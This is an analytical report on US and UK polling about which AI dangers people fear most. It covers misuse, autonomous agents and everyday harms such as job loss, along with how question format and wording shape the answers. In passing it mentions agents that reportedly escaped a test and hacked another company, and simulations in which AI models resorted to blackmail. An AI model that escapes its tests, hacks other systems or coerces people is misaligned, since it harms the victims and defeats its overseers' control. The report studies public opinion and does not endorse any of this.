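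- **Speed of development.** Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure of 63 percent for February. A survey that YouGov (2026) conducted in early May put it at 71 percent. In AP-NORC's autumn poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. The wording and the answer options differed, but there is no sign here of a leap after the summer.

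The events may still have had an effect that general questions would miss. People could keep the same overall opinion of AI but change what they worry about, for example by worrying less about chatbots giving bad advice and more about agents breaking into computers. YouGov could look for such a change by repeating its extinction question, since its April survey came before both the incident and the September warnings.

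### Films and headlines

Sceptics can object, with some evidence, that people who tell a pollster they fear AI are repeating what they have seen in films or in the week's news. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when he talked to the Associated Press about AI and human control, and said that "people relate to that" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). His main concern was jobs, including his own. Someone like him may think of the film when a pollster mentions human control.

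Films can't easily explain the increase between 2025 and 2026, however, because *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and respondents in both YouGov surveys had had decades to see it. Between the two surveys, the share who thought AI already was, or was likely to become, more intelligent than people fell from 60 to 54 percent. If respondents were simply picturing a superior machine intelligence, both figures would probably have risen.

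Headlines are a more plausible influence, though those of summer and autumn 2026 came too late to affect the April survey. News can also influence people without misleading them. Someone who becomes more worried after a company admits that its agents escaped a test and hacked another firm has learned something relevant. Most people also know about AI-assisted terrorism only from the news, so the objection would apply to much of the fear of misuse as well.

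Respondents don't seem to have accepted every warning, either. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Since 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in these leaders, many people must generally distrust them but still think they are sincere about the danger.

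Jain's figures strengthen the objection. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-seven percent considered human extinction from AI likely, but nearly all of them (25 percent of voters) left AI off that list. This suggests that many people hold the belief lightly, perhaps because they picked it up without thinking much about what it would mean. But voters may also choose issues they expect politicians to act on, or problems that affect them now. Theusch told the Associated Press that he didn't know where AI would end up and couldn't do anything to control it. A voter who feels that powerless could be quite frightened of AI and still name grocery prices as a more important issue.

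## The view that everyday harms come before both

When Americans explain in their own words why AI is risky, more of them mention people becoming lazy, isolated or misinformed than mention criminals or machines beyond human control. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025, in which 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked this group for their main reason and sorted the answers into categories, counting an answer in two categories if it gave two reasons. The figure for job loss comes from *What Do Americans Think About Artificial Intelligence?*, a summary of the survey on the website New Space Economy.

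| Reason for rating the risks high | Share of those who did so |
|---|---|
| Weaker human skills and connections | 27% |
| Harm to accurate information | 18% |
| Doubts about people's ability to control AI | 17% |
| Crime and other nefarious uses | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |

As a share of all adults, these figures are a little over two-fifths lower. About 15 percent of Americans rated the risks high and mentioned skills or connections, about 10 percent rated them high and mentioned control, and about 6 percent rated them high and mentioned nefarious uses. Everyday harms come first here, but no single worry dominates. Another everyday harm, false or mistaken output, was the most common answer in the survey Civiqs (2025) conducted that summer.

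In Pew Research Center's survey, control came six points above misuse, the opposite of the order in the Civiqs answers. The margin of error on that gap is only about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A more likely one is that the two surveys grouped answers differently. Under the control heading, Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a man in his sixties who complained that society would be too slow to regulate the technology. Civiqs put answers like his in a separate group. Some of the 17 percent Pew counted under control were probably worried about weak laws, so the share who feared autonomous AI would be lower than 17 percent.

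The low figure for job loss is also surprising, because most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs.

### Jobs and privacy

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Pew reports that 71 percent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, while only 5 percent expected more. With samples this large, a seven-point rise is far more than chance would produce. The rise was largest among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 percent.

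In the same survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, and the share has hardly changed since. The exception is adults under 30, whose share rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026. The question doesn't identify what concerns people, and someone who fears a rogue agent would also choose "more concerned", so the result offers only weak support for putting everyday harms first.

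Americans are also pessimistic about privacy. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 71 percent expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3 percent expected it to become more secure. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports on an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 63 percent thought AI mostly hurt people's privacy and 13 percent thought it helped. On job creation, 56 percent thought it mostly hurt and 21 percent thought it helped. Voters were much more evenly divided about AI's effect on their own lives, with 30 percent seeing harm, 26 percent seeing help and 43 percent seeing no difference.

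These are predictions and judgements rather than worries. A retired teacher may be sure that AI will replace thousands of call-centre workers and not worry about it. That could explain why so few of Pew's respondents gave job loss as their reason in 2025, even though a large majority would probably have agreed that it was coming.

Workers' answers about their own jobs are consistent with this. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 64 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Among employed people, 41 percent expected fewer jobs in their own industry. Thirty-six percent of employed people were concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut, though only 14 percent were very concerned.

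Other surveys also find that people see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 49 percent put AI in the top two of five risk categories for society, and 24 percent did so for themselves. Much of the worry about everyday harms such as job loss and weaker privacy is worry on behalf of other people, as worry about terrorism usually is. Direct experience may therefore not fully explain why these harms rank above more remote catastrophes.

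### Are these worries a sign of ignorance?

Someone who thinks autonomous AI is the real danger might argue that the public worries about jobs and false information because it doesn't understand the technology. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial test of this argument. It compares an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults with a survey of 1,013 experts, whom Pew found among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

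| Extremely or very concerned about | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

Experts were at least as concerned as the public about inaccurate information and bias, so ignorance can't fully explain those worries. Many people in both groups also worried about impersonation and the misuse of data.

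The large disagreement between experts and the public is about jobs. Thirty-nine percent of the experts expected fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 64 percent of the public. But experts were sometimes more pessimistic about particular occupations. For example, 62 percent of them expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. Experts may be less pessimistic overall because they think new jobs will replace the old ones, or because they feel safer themselves, since 76 percent expected AI to benefit them personally. Pew surveyed them in 2024, and AI has become far more capable since, so their views on jobs may well have changed.

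The comparison provides little evidence about how everyday harms rank against loss of control, because the worries McClain and colleagues highlight are about everyday harms and misuse.

### AI among the causes of extinction

Another argument for treating fear of autonomous AI as secondary is that people think other dangers are more likely to end humanity. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens which causes of human extinction were most likely and let them pick up to three. Fifty-five percent picked nuclear war, 34 percent climate change, 26 percent a pandemic and 22 percent an asteroid. Robots or AI came fifth with 16 percent, one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis.

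The format lowers AI's share because respondents could pick only three causes. Someone who thinks AI is the fourth most likely cause can't pick it, however likely they think it is. Picking another cause also leaves fewer picks for AI, and 56 percent of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. When YouGov asked in 2023 how concerned people were about nine possible causes, AI still ranked below a pandemic and climate change, but above an asteroid. People may consider an asteroid a plausible way for humanity to end without being especially concerned about it.

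The list also doesn't measure concern about everyday harms, since people wouldn't name job loss as a cause of extinction. It shows that most Americans in 2025 did not see AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction, but they could still fear a runaway system more than unemployment.

Judging by Jain's poll, everyday harms do not make AI a leading political issue either, although some of the voters who named the economy may have been thinking of AI's effect on jobs.

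### What repeats from one survey to the next

A single list can mislead, so it helps to check which results recur across pollsters. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers mainly American and British surveys up to 2024. Its most consistent finding on risk is that people expect AI to increase unemployment. This expectation was widespread well before ChatGPT. In Monmouth University's polls, 72 percent of Americans thought in 2015 that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and 73 percent thought so in January 2023.

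Job loss also tends to come first when people pick from a list. In 2023, Public First gave Americans and Britons a list of seven risks from advanced AI, and unemployment was the top choice in both countries, picked by 44 percent of Americans and 49 percent of Britons. More dangerous military robots came second. A British government survey that year let people choose up to three of nine risks. Forty-five percent chose job displacement, 35 percent a loss of human creativity and problem-solving, and 34 percent humans losing control over AI. Cybercrime and terrorism got 23 percent, as did misinformation.

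The order of the other risks varies much more between surveys. In the British government's list, loss of control came 11 points above cybercrime and terrorism. But when another 2023 survey asked people in both countries to rate extreme risks separately, slightly more were worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons than about losing control. A survey in 21 countries found that Americans and Britons were most concerned about misuse, job loss, invasions of privacy and impersonal services. In Germany, where researchers asked almost 15,000 adults an open-ended question, the most common ethical concern was whether people can control AI.

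The reviewers conclude that nobody can yet firmly rank the risks of AI, because surveys differ in the risks they list, their questions and the period they cover. They are more willing to say that AI ranks low among global risks, though they describe the evidence as limited and out of date. They also predicted that concern about AI would grow.

One study in the review suggests why everyday harms so often rank high. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 400 American voters in October 2023 how likely various harms were and how bad they would be. The voters thought economic instability, loss of privacy and the decline of knowledge were more likely than not within a decade or two, but that terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of civilisation, and extinction would be the worst. People will therefore rank everyday harms above catastrophes if a question makes them think about probability,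 and the reverse if it makes them think about severity.

### A ranked list of sixteen concerns

The most detailed recent ranking comes from *What concerns people about AI?* by Travis M. on Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. 403 Americans recruited online in October 2025 rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). They saw the concerns one at a time, in random order, each with a definition.

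False information, including deepfakes, ranked first among the concerns, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control such as mass surveillance, and job loss. Concentration of power, autonomous weapons, and people ceding more and more control to AI ranked fifth, sixth and seventh. Superintelligence, defined as an AI that far surpasses human abilities and might shape civilisation in harmful ways, ranked only thirteenth. The average rating was above "somewhat concerned" for everything except the possibility that AI systems might suffer.

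The sample is small, so the exact order in the middle of the list could easily be due to chance. The top three concerns scored clearly higher than everything from fifth place down, but job loss, in fourth place, was close enough to overlap with them. Half of the participants also read a longer description of each concern, with examples. This raised the average rating by 0.14 points, which could be chance, so vivid examples probably did not produce these results.

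If false information counts as an everyday harm, an everyday harm tops this ranking. If it counts as misuse, the top three concerns are all misuse, and the study is evidence against the view that everyday harms come first.

### When an everyday harm is also misuse

Most everyday harms result from human decisions, such as an employer replacing staff or a scammer making a deepfake. If every harm that involved a human decision counted as misuse, the everyday category would be almost empty.

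A narrower test is whether the harm is how the person gets what they want. A swindler profits only if the victim loses money. An employer who replaces clerks with software wants lower costs, and would save just as much if every clerk found a better job the next day. By this test the swindler is misusing AI and the employer is not, even if the clerks end up worse off than the swindler's victim. Most everyday harms include cases of both kinds:

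| Everyday harm | A case that is also misuse | A case that is not |
|---|---|---|
| False information | A government floods social media with fake news reports | A chatbot invents the dose of a medicine |
| Weaker privacy | A stalker uses AI to work out where someone lives | A faulty system exposes customers' records |
| Job loss | A manager uses AI to find and dismiss union members | A firm automates its invoices to save money |
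| Declining skills | A company designs a tutoring app to keep pupils dependent on it | Pupils stop drafting their own essays |

Survey categories rarely separate these cases. One man quoted by Pew Research Center was afraid of criminals faking people's voices, and Pew counted his answer under nefarious uses. Another said that AI can create misinformation much faster than people can, and Pew counted his answer under harm to accurate information. Both may have been thinking of deliberate deception.

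If all of Pew's answers about false information count as misuse, the misuse total would be at most 29 percent (11 plus 18), and less if some people mentioned both. Weaker skills and connections stood at 27 percent. Misuse would therefore lead only if nearly every complaint about false information was about deliberate deception and almost nobody gave both reasons. Even then, a lead of at most two points would be within the margin of error. If half of those complaints were about chatbots making mistakes, misuse would reach 20 percent at most, and the everyday harm would stay clearly ahead.

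The British government's list is more sensitive to the change. Cybercrime and terrorism, combined with misinformation, would reach between 23 and 46 percent, depending on how many people picked both, compared with 45 percent for job displacement. In the Fox News poll, counting the whole privacy item as misuse would put misuse seven points above harm to job creation. That would be too broad, because many people who think AI hurts privacy presumably mean companies that collect more data than customers would like, which only some definitions count as misuse.

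Clearer Thinking's definitions are less ambiguous. Its item on false information describes deepfakes and swarms of bots that pretend to be human, and the longer description is about propaganda campaigns, so participants were mostly rating misuse. Even without that item, scams and authoritarian control scored higher than job loss. Hacking also ranked above job loss in the ABC News poll.

Everyday harms therefore don't reliably come before misuse, but the evidence that they come before autonomous AI is stronger. Weaker skills came up more often than doubts about control in Pew's open-ended answers, job loss ranked above loss of control in the British list, and Clearer Thinking's participants put job loss above both ceding control and superintelligence. The main complication is that a gradual loss of control can look like an everyday harm. A teacher in Pew's survey listed curiosity, critical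 thinking and creativity among the traits that AI is "slowly taking over from us". She was worried about children who never learn to think for themselves, and Pew reasonably counted her answer under human skills. But people who can no longer do a task may also be unable to tell when an AI system is doing it badly, so some who worry about lost skills may also worry about losing control.

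## How question format and wording change which fear comes first

The three views conflict less than they seem to, because each relies mainly on a different kind of question. The claim that people fear misuse most comes from questions that make them choose between misuse and autonomous AI, while the claim that fear of autonomous AI is as widespread comes from questions that ask them to rate each danger separately, so both can be true. A forced choice between misuse and autonomous AI also can't show whether people worry more about job loss than about either.

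| Format | Survey | Misuse | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 52% | 33% |
| Separate ratings | YouGov, 2026 | 69% (criminal activities) | 80% (decline of human oversight) |
| Pick up to three from a list | British government, 2023 | 23% (cybercrime and terrorism) | 34% (humans losing control) |
| Open-ended | Civiqs, 2025 | 14% | 8% |
| Open-ended, asked of people who rated AI's risks high | Pew, 2025 | 11% | 17% |

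Format can't explain every difference in the table. The two open-ended surveys gave opposite results, probably because Civiqs and Pew sorted answers about weak regulation differently. The British list and the Quinnipiac question produced different rankings, but they come from different countries and years. The British list also had a separate option for misinformation, which may have drawn picks away from misuse. An everyday harm ranked first in the British list and in both open-ended surveys.

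Experts' rankings also depend on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 AI experts to choose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent and also ranked near the top when experts rated severity. But overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the concerns and twentieth by severity. Format may not be the only cause, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose concerns from the full list.

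### One hundred invented respondents

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people about each danger separately and finds that 85 are worried about misuse and 75 about autonomous AI. Those numbers add up to 160, so at least 60 people must be worried about both. Say that 65 are, while 20 worry only about misuse, 10 only about autonomous AI, and 5 about neither. The pollster then asks all 100 to choose between the two dangers.

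| Worried about | People | Pick misuse | Pick autonomous AI | Pick neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 65 | 32 | 23 | 10 |
| Misuse only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous AI only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 33 | 15 |

The result is 52 for human misuse and 33 for autonomous AI, as in the Quinnipiac poll. Of the 75 people worried about autonomous AI, 42 did not pick it, so reporting that a third of the public fears autonomous AI would leave out more than half of the people worried about it.

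Separate ratings don't determine the result of a forced choice either, because it depends on which danger the 65 people worried about both would pick. If all of them picked misuse, misuse would lead 85 to 10. If all of them picked autonomous AI, it would lead 75 to 20.

The forced choice would also split 52 to 33 if 52 people feared only misuse, 33 feared only autonomous AI and 15 feared neither, but separate ratings would then be 52 and 33 instead of 85 and 75. YouGov's ratings make such a public unlikely. About 80 percent of people were concerned about deepfakes and about as many were concerned about declining human oversight, so most must have been concerned about both.

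### Strength of feeling and missing opinions

Separate ratings record some of the strength of feeling that a forced choice misses, but they don't show which danger people fear more when they give both the same score. On a four-point scale, for example, someone might answer "very worried" about both but readily pick one if asked to choose.

Lists don't measure how strong each fear is either, and people may skip items that apply to them. Pew Research Center (2019) tested for such skipping by asking 4,581 American adults whether they or a close relative had been through events such as losing a home to foreclosure. Half of them, chosen at random, ticked all the events that applied, and the other half answered yes or no to each one. The yes-or-no group generally reported more events. The experiment was about experiences, not worries, but it suggests that people may leave a danger unticked even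 when it concerns them.

The share of people without an opinion also depends on the format. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 12 percent gave no opinion when they had to choose between the two dangers, compared with about 2 percent when they rated the threat to human survival. Apparently some people who can say how worried they are can't or won't rank their worries. They may fear both dangers equally or not know what an AI agent is, but the published figures don't separate these reasons.

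When this many people don't answer a question, the results may also depend on how the pollster contacts them. When Pew Research Center moved its surveys from telephone to online, results tended to change more on questions that had drawn many "don't know" answers by phone. Quinnipiac interviews by telephone, so an online version of its forced choice could give a noticeably different split.

### "Used by humans" and "autonomous AI agents"

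Quinnipiac's misuse option covers every human actor, so it is broader than the other option, which covers only AI agents. This probably leads more people to choose misuse, because more of them will find something in it that they fear.

But a narrower option can get more picks than a broader one. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and just over 50% chose domestic policy. It asked the other half to choose between domestic policy and the war on terrorism, which is only one part of foreign policy, and just over 50% chose the war on terrorism. The narrower option was more vivid four months after the September 11 attacks. "Autonomous AI agents" may have had a similar advantage in September 2026, after a summer of news about them.

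The term is also less familiar than "humans". People who don't know it might choose the option they understand or give no opinion, and either would lower the share choosing autonomous AI. But some might find an unfamiliar term more alarming. Pollsters could check by asking respondents whether they had heard of AI agents and comparing the choices of those who had with those who hadn't.

The phrase "to do harm" could lead fewer respondents to choose the misuse option, because it implies intent. A company that releases an unsafe system to beat a competitor doesn't intend harm, so a respondent who fears careless companies may not think the option describes that fear. Others will choose it anyway because humans are still responsible for the harm.

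A more balanced question might be: "Which worries you more, people deliberately using AI to cause serious harm, or AI systems causing serious harm by doing things that nobody told them to do?" Both options use everyday words and describe the same degree of harm. They also make it clearer where mixed cases belong. An attack on a hospital by AI agents falls under the first option if a government ordered it, and under the second if the agents acted against their orders. Half the respondents should hear the options in reverse order, in case people favour the one they heard last.

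No published experiment appears to have compared Quinnipiac's wording with a more balanced pair, so the size and direction of any effect are uncertain.

### An experiment on describing AI as a person

The two options also differ in grammar. In one, humans use AI as a tool, and in the other, AI agents do the harm themselves. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on treating AI as if it were a person, that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" may encourage readers to think of an intentional speaker. If so, "agents doing harm" might make respondents picture a machine with hostile aims, which could frighten some and seem absurd to others.

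Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes people's views of it. Between January and May 2026, they collected 900 responses from Americans without a computer science background through Prolific, a website where people do paid studies. They excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, which left 815 responses. The sample was fairly young, with a median age of 37, and leaned Democratic.

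Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of published articles, and then answered more questions. The articles covered either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The researchers randomly assigned each person a topic and a version with or without language that made AI sound human. To remove that language, they replaced human verbs, for example saying that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it, or rewrote sentences to describe people using the AI as a tool. They kept the content otherwise the same.

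Participants rated their agreement with three statements about loss of control before the reading and three after it, on a five-point scale. One of the later statements was that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems. Participants also read short scenarios and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gave wrong information about allergies and a customer nearly died.

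The table shows how much more the answers changed among people who read the human-like version than among those who read the other version. A negative number for responsibility means more blame.

| Outcome | Language models | Recommendation systems | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control | +0.12 | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| Responsibility rank of the AI system | −0.06 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
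| Responsibility rank of the user | +0.06 | −0.08 | −0.01 |

These effects are tiny. The largest is 0.12 points on the five-point scale, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that big about one time in eight (p = 0.12).

Hou and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor for each outcome. For loss of control, with both topics combined, it was 7.1, meaning the results were about seven times as probable if human-like language had no effect as they were if it had an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible. The factors were 7.3 for the AI system's responsibility and 6.7 for the user's. The evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, which also included jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society, and was inconclusive for the other.

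The evidence is weaker for language models alone. The factor for loss of control was only 1.9, which the researchers count as inconclusive, and it fell to 1.1 when they assumed that any real effect would be smaller. So there may still be a small effect on how people think about chatbots. Repeated exposure over months could also have an effect that a single session can't show.

The experiment changed the articles people read, not the questions, so it doesn't directly test Quinnipiac's options. A forced choice might be more sensitive to wording, because a small nudge can change the answer of someone who is almost undecided. Still, several pages of human-like language made almost no difference, which gives some reason to doubt that the grammar of one phrase explains a 19-point lead.

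### Question order and introductions

Agreement with the statements about loss of control fell in every group, including among people who read human-like language. The most likely reason is that the statements shown after the reading were more extreme. Those shown before it made milder claims, for example that AI can influence people's opinions. Everyone saw the statements in the same order, so within any one group the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the new statements. Comparing groups avoids this problem because they all answered the same questions.

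The topic of the articles seems to have mattered much more than their style. Agreement fell by an average of 0.35 points among people who read about language models and 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. Someone who has just read about film suggestions may be thinking of a harmless kind of AI when asked about losing control. A poll could accidentally create a similar effect by asking about shopping recommendations just before dangerous AI.

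Earlier questions can affect later answers in ways that are hard to predict. According to Effortmark's book review, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* reproduced some order effects in its experiments but not others, and found no simple explanation. Some of the effects were very large. Effortmark advises keeping the questions in the same order when repeating a survey.

Question order could push answers toward either AI fear. People who first rate the threat to human survival may still be thinking of runaway systems when they choose between the two dangers. Or they may feel they have already expressed that fear and use the next question to mention misuse. No experiment seems to have varied the order of these questions.

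An introduction read to respondents could also affect which fear they choose. Quinnipiac's press release begins by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, but that doesn't mean interviewers read those words to respondents. If they had, more respondents would probably have chosen autonomous AI, just as a reminder about AI-assisted fraud would probably have led more to choose misuse.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a fifth group in the study by Hou and colleagues. These 97 people read a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of danger, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Afterwards, their view of AI's effect on society was 0.40 points more negative, and their confidence in safety testing was 0.32 points lower. Both changes were far too large to be due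 to chance.

The group that read warnings showed no clear change on loss of control. Its agreement fell by 0.14 points, but agreement fell by more in the other groups, so the warnings may well have increased worry. This group ended up about 0.2 points higher than people who read about language models and about 0.6 points higher than people who read about recommendation systems.

A single sentence at the start of a poll question would presumably have a smaller effect than several pages of warnings. The study also didn't ask people to choose between misuse and autonomous AI. No published experiment appears to have shown a random half of respondents a recent warning before asking them to make that choice.

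### Offering "both equally"

Many people may choose a middle answer if a pollster offers one. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June about the growing use of AI in daily life, 37 percent said they were equally concerned and excited. That question compares a hope with a worry, so the share could be lower or higher if a question compared two worries.

The effect of a "both equally" option on the ranking would depend on who chose it. Suppose 37 of the 100 invented respondents did, including the 10 who were worried about both but couldn't choose and 27 who had picked a side. If those 27 came from the two sides in proportion, misuse would lead by about 36 to 22. If all of them had picked misuse, autonomous AI would lead by 33 to 25.

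Misuse could therefore lose its majority, or even its lead, without anyone changing their mind. But a middle answer also lets people avoid thinking about the question, so "both equally" will include some people who have a preference and some who have no view. A pollster can recover part of the ranking by asking everyone who chooses "both equally" which way they lean. No experiment seems to have tested this option for these two fears.

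### Testing both formats in one sample

Quinnipiac's forced choice and YouGov's ratings differ in wording, timing and who took part, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format. A randomised survey experiment could. The pollster would randomly assign half of one sample to choose between the two dangers and the other half to rate each danger from 0 to 10, using the same words to describe them. The pollster would also randomise the order of the dangers and offer a "both equally" option to a random part of the forced-choice half.

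In the ratings half, the pollster would count the people who scored misuse higher, those who scored autonomous AI higher, and those who scored the two equally. Those counts give a lead that researchers can compare with the lead in the forced choice. If the survey had 4,581 people, as Pew's experiment on lists did, and lost about as much precision to weighting as Quinnipiac's did, the margin of error on the difference between the two leads would be about 7 points.

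If misuse led by about 19 points in both the forced-choice half and the ratings half, the preference would not depend on the format. If it led by 19 points in the forced choice but only 5 in the ratings, with most people giving both dangers the same high score, much of the forced-choice lead would come from making people choose between two fears they hold about equally.

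## Whether the two fears go together, and who holds which

Many Americans hold both fears, if only because each is so common. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 81 percent of respondents were concerned about deepfakes and 80 percent about declining human oversight. Even if the two worries were unrelated, about 65 percent would hold both (0.81 × 0.80). The fears go together only if people who hold one are more likely than everyone else to hold the other. Percentages for the whole sample can't show that, so researchers have to compare each person's answers to both questions.

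### Eighteen scenarios rated by voters and experts

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues made this comparison in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), using survey answers from October 2023. They recruited 400 American registered voters through an online platform for paid studies and kept 396. They also emailed 8,000 people who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 120 took part. Because only 1.5 percent of those emailed took part, these experts may have been unusually worried or unusually relaxed about AI.

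Each person saw 18 scenarios in random order. They used one slider to rate how likely each scenario was within a decade or two, from 0 to 100 percent, and another to rate its impact, from negligible to catastrophic. Three scenarios were about misuse: a terrorist attack with a biological or chemical weapon, a terrorist attack with autonomous AI weapons, and major cyberattacks. Another three were existential: AI taking over the world's governments, the collapse of civilisation, and human extinction.

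The researchers then calculated correlations between the ratings. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that knowing one rating doesn't help predict the other. The table shows the correlations they reported for impact.

| Pair of scenarios | Voters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack, attack with AI weapons | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Biological or chemical attack, cyberattacks | 0.60 | 0.63 |
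| AI takeover of governments, collapse of civilisation | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AI takeover of governments, human extinction | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two ratings have in common, so 0.71 means about half.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted scenarios as a cluster if their correlations were above 0.5. The misuse scenarios formed one cluster and the existential scenarios another. The researchers describe no cluster that joins the two directly, although voters' likelihood estimates for both tended to rise with their estimates for geopolitical risks and for a financial meltdown. This suggests that the two fears are related but distinct. They could still be fairly strongly linked, since a correlation of 0.45 would have missed the cut-off.

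The separation may also reflect the size of the disaster more than who causes it. All three existential scenarios would upend the whole world, while the misuse scenarios were attacks on particular targets. The cyberattack question was in the misuse group, but its example described advanced AI infiltrating power grids and mentioned no attacker. The extinction question gave no cause. A question about a small accident caused by a disobedient AI agent would have helped separate severity from responsibility.

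### How far to trust the correlations

Some people drag every slider far to the right, and others barely move them from zero, where these sliders started. These differences raise all the correlations, even between unrelated fears.

Careless or changeable answers have the opposite effect. When Annenberg asked the same Americans twice in 2026 what impact AI would have on the country, about four months apart, the two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.64. If a question doesn't correlate perfectly with itself, it can't correlate perfectly with another one either. The usual correction is

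underlying correlation = observed correlation / √( reliability₁ × reliability₂ )

where each reliability is the correlation of a question with itself when the same people answer it again. Suppose ratings of misuse and autonomous AI had a correlation of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.64 each. The underlying correlation would be 0.40 / 0.64, or about 0.63. This correction would probably be too large for the 2023 study, because people are more consistent within ten minutes than over four months, and some of Annenberg's respondents will have really changed their minds.

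The average ratings have fewer of these problems. Experts and voters both rated existential risks as less likely than everyday harms but more damaging. Compared with experts, voters rated misuse as especially damaging and existential risks as more likely. They also rated misuse as more likely, but the evidence for that difference was weaker (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001 for the other two).

These averages are imprecise. Weighting had a design effect of 2.8, which made the voter sample about as informative as a random sample of 140 people. The fieldwork also took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when few voters can have had AI agents in mind.

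### Whether misuse replaces the other danger or adds to it

People who have thought hard about AI disagree about how the two dangers relate. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised 2026), Truong, Puranam and Koçak analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They used three language models to summarise each guest's views and break them into chains of premises leading to a conclusion. They then paired every optimistic argument about human survival with every pessimistic one from a different guest. The conclusions conflicted in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs.

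The guests disagreed about whether the risk is human misuse or AI acting autonomously. On one view, AI has no aims of its own, so the only danger is that people will misuse it. The argument that AI lacks dangerous drives because people designed it, whereas animals evolved, fits this view. Truong and colleagues found this argument in six optimistic chains.

On the other view, misuse adds to the danger. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is effectively impossible to control, expected systems to keep improving and modifying themselves while interacting with malevolent people. For example, a criminal who removes an agent's safeguards makes the agent more likely to do something that even the criminal didn't intend.

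Most of the root disagreements over human survival were about how the world works. About 40 percent concerned causes and 26 percent concerned forecasts, while 11 percent concerned values. If that is right, evidence about how agents behave could bring some of these people closer to agreement.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, so the models seem to have summarised the guests' arguments well. But the results don't show how common either view is among the public. The guests include AI researchers, technology executives and other prominent people whom one host chose to interview, and the researchers acknowledge that these guests are not a random sample of lay opinion.

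The September Quinnipiac University Poll gives a rough limit on how many Americans could hold the first view. About 27 percent were unconcerned about human survival or had no opinion on it. Even if all of them were among the 52 percent who chose misuse, that leaves 25 percent of the sample who chose misuse and were also concerned about survival. They make up nearly half of those who put misuse first, and the true share is probably higher, since some of the unconcerned presumably chose agents or didn't answer. The limit is only indirect because the survival question also covers harm done by people.

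YouGov could answer this better with data it already has. Each of its 2026 respondents rated a random 10 of 15 outcomes, so roughly 470 people should have rated both deepfakes and human oversight. Cross-tabulating the two ratings would show whether people who worry about one also tend to worry about the other.

### Party differences

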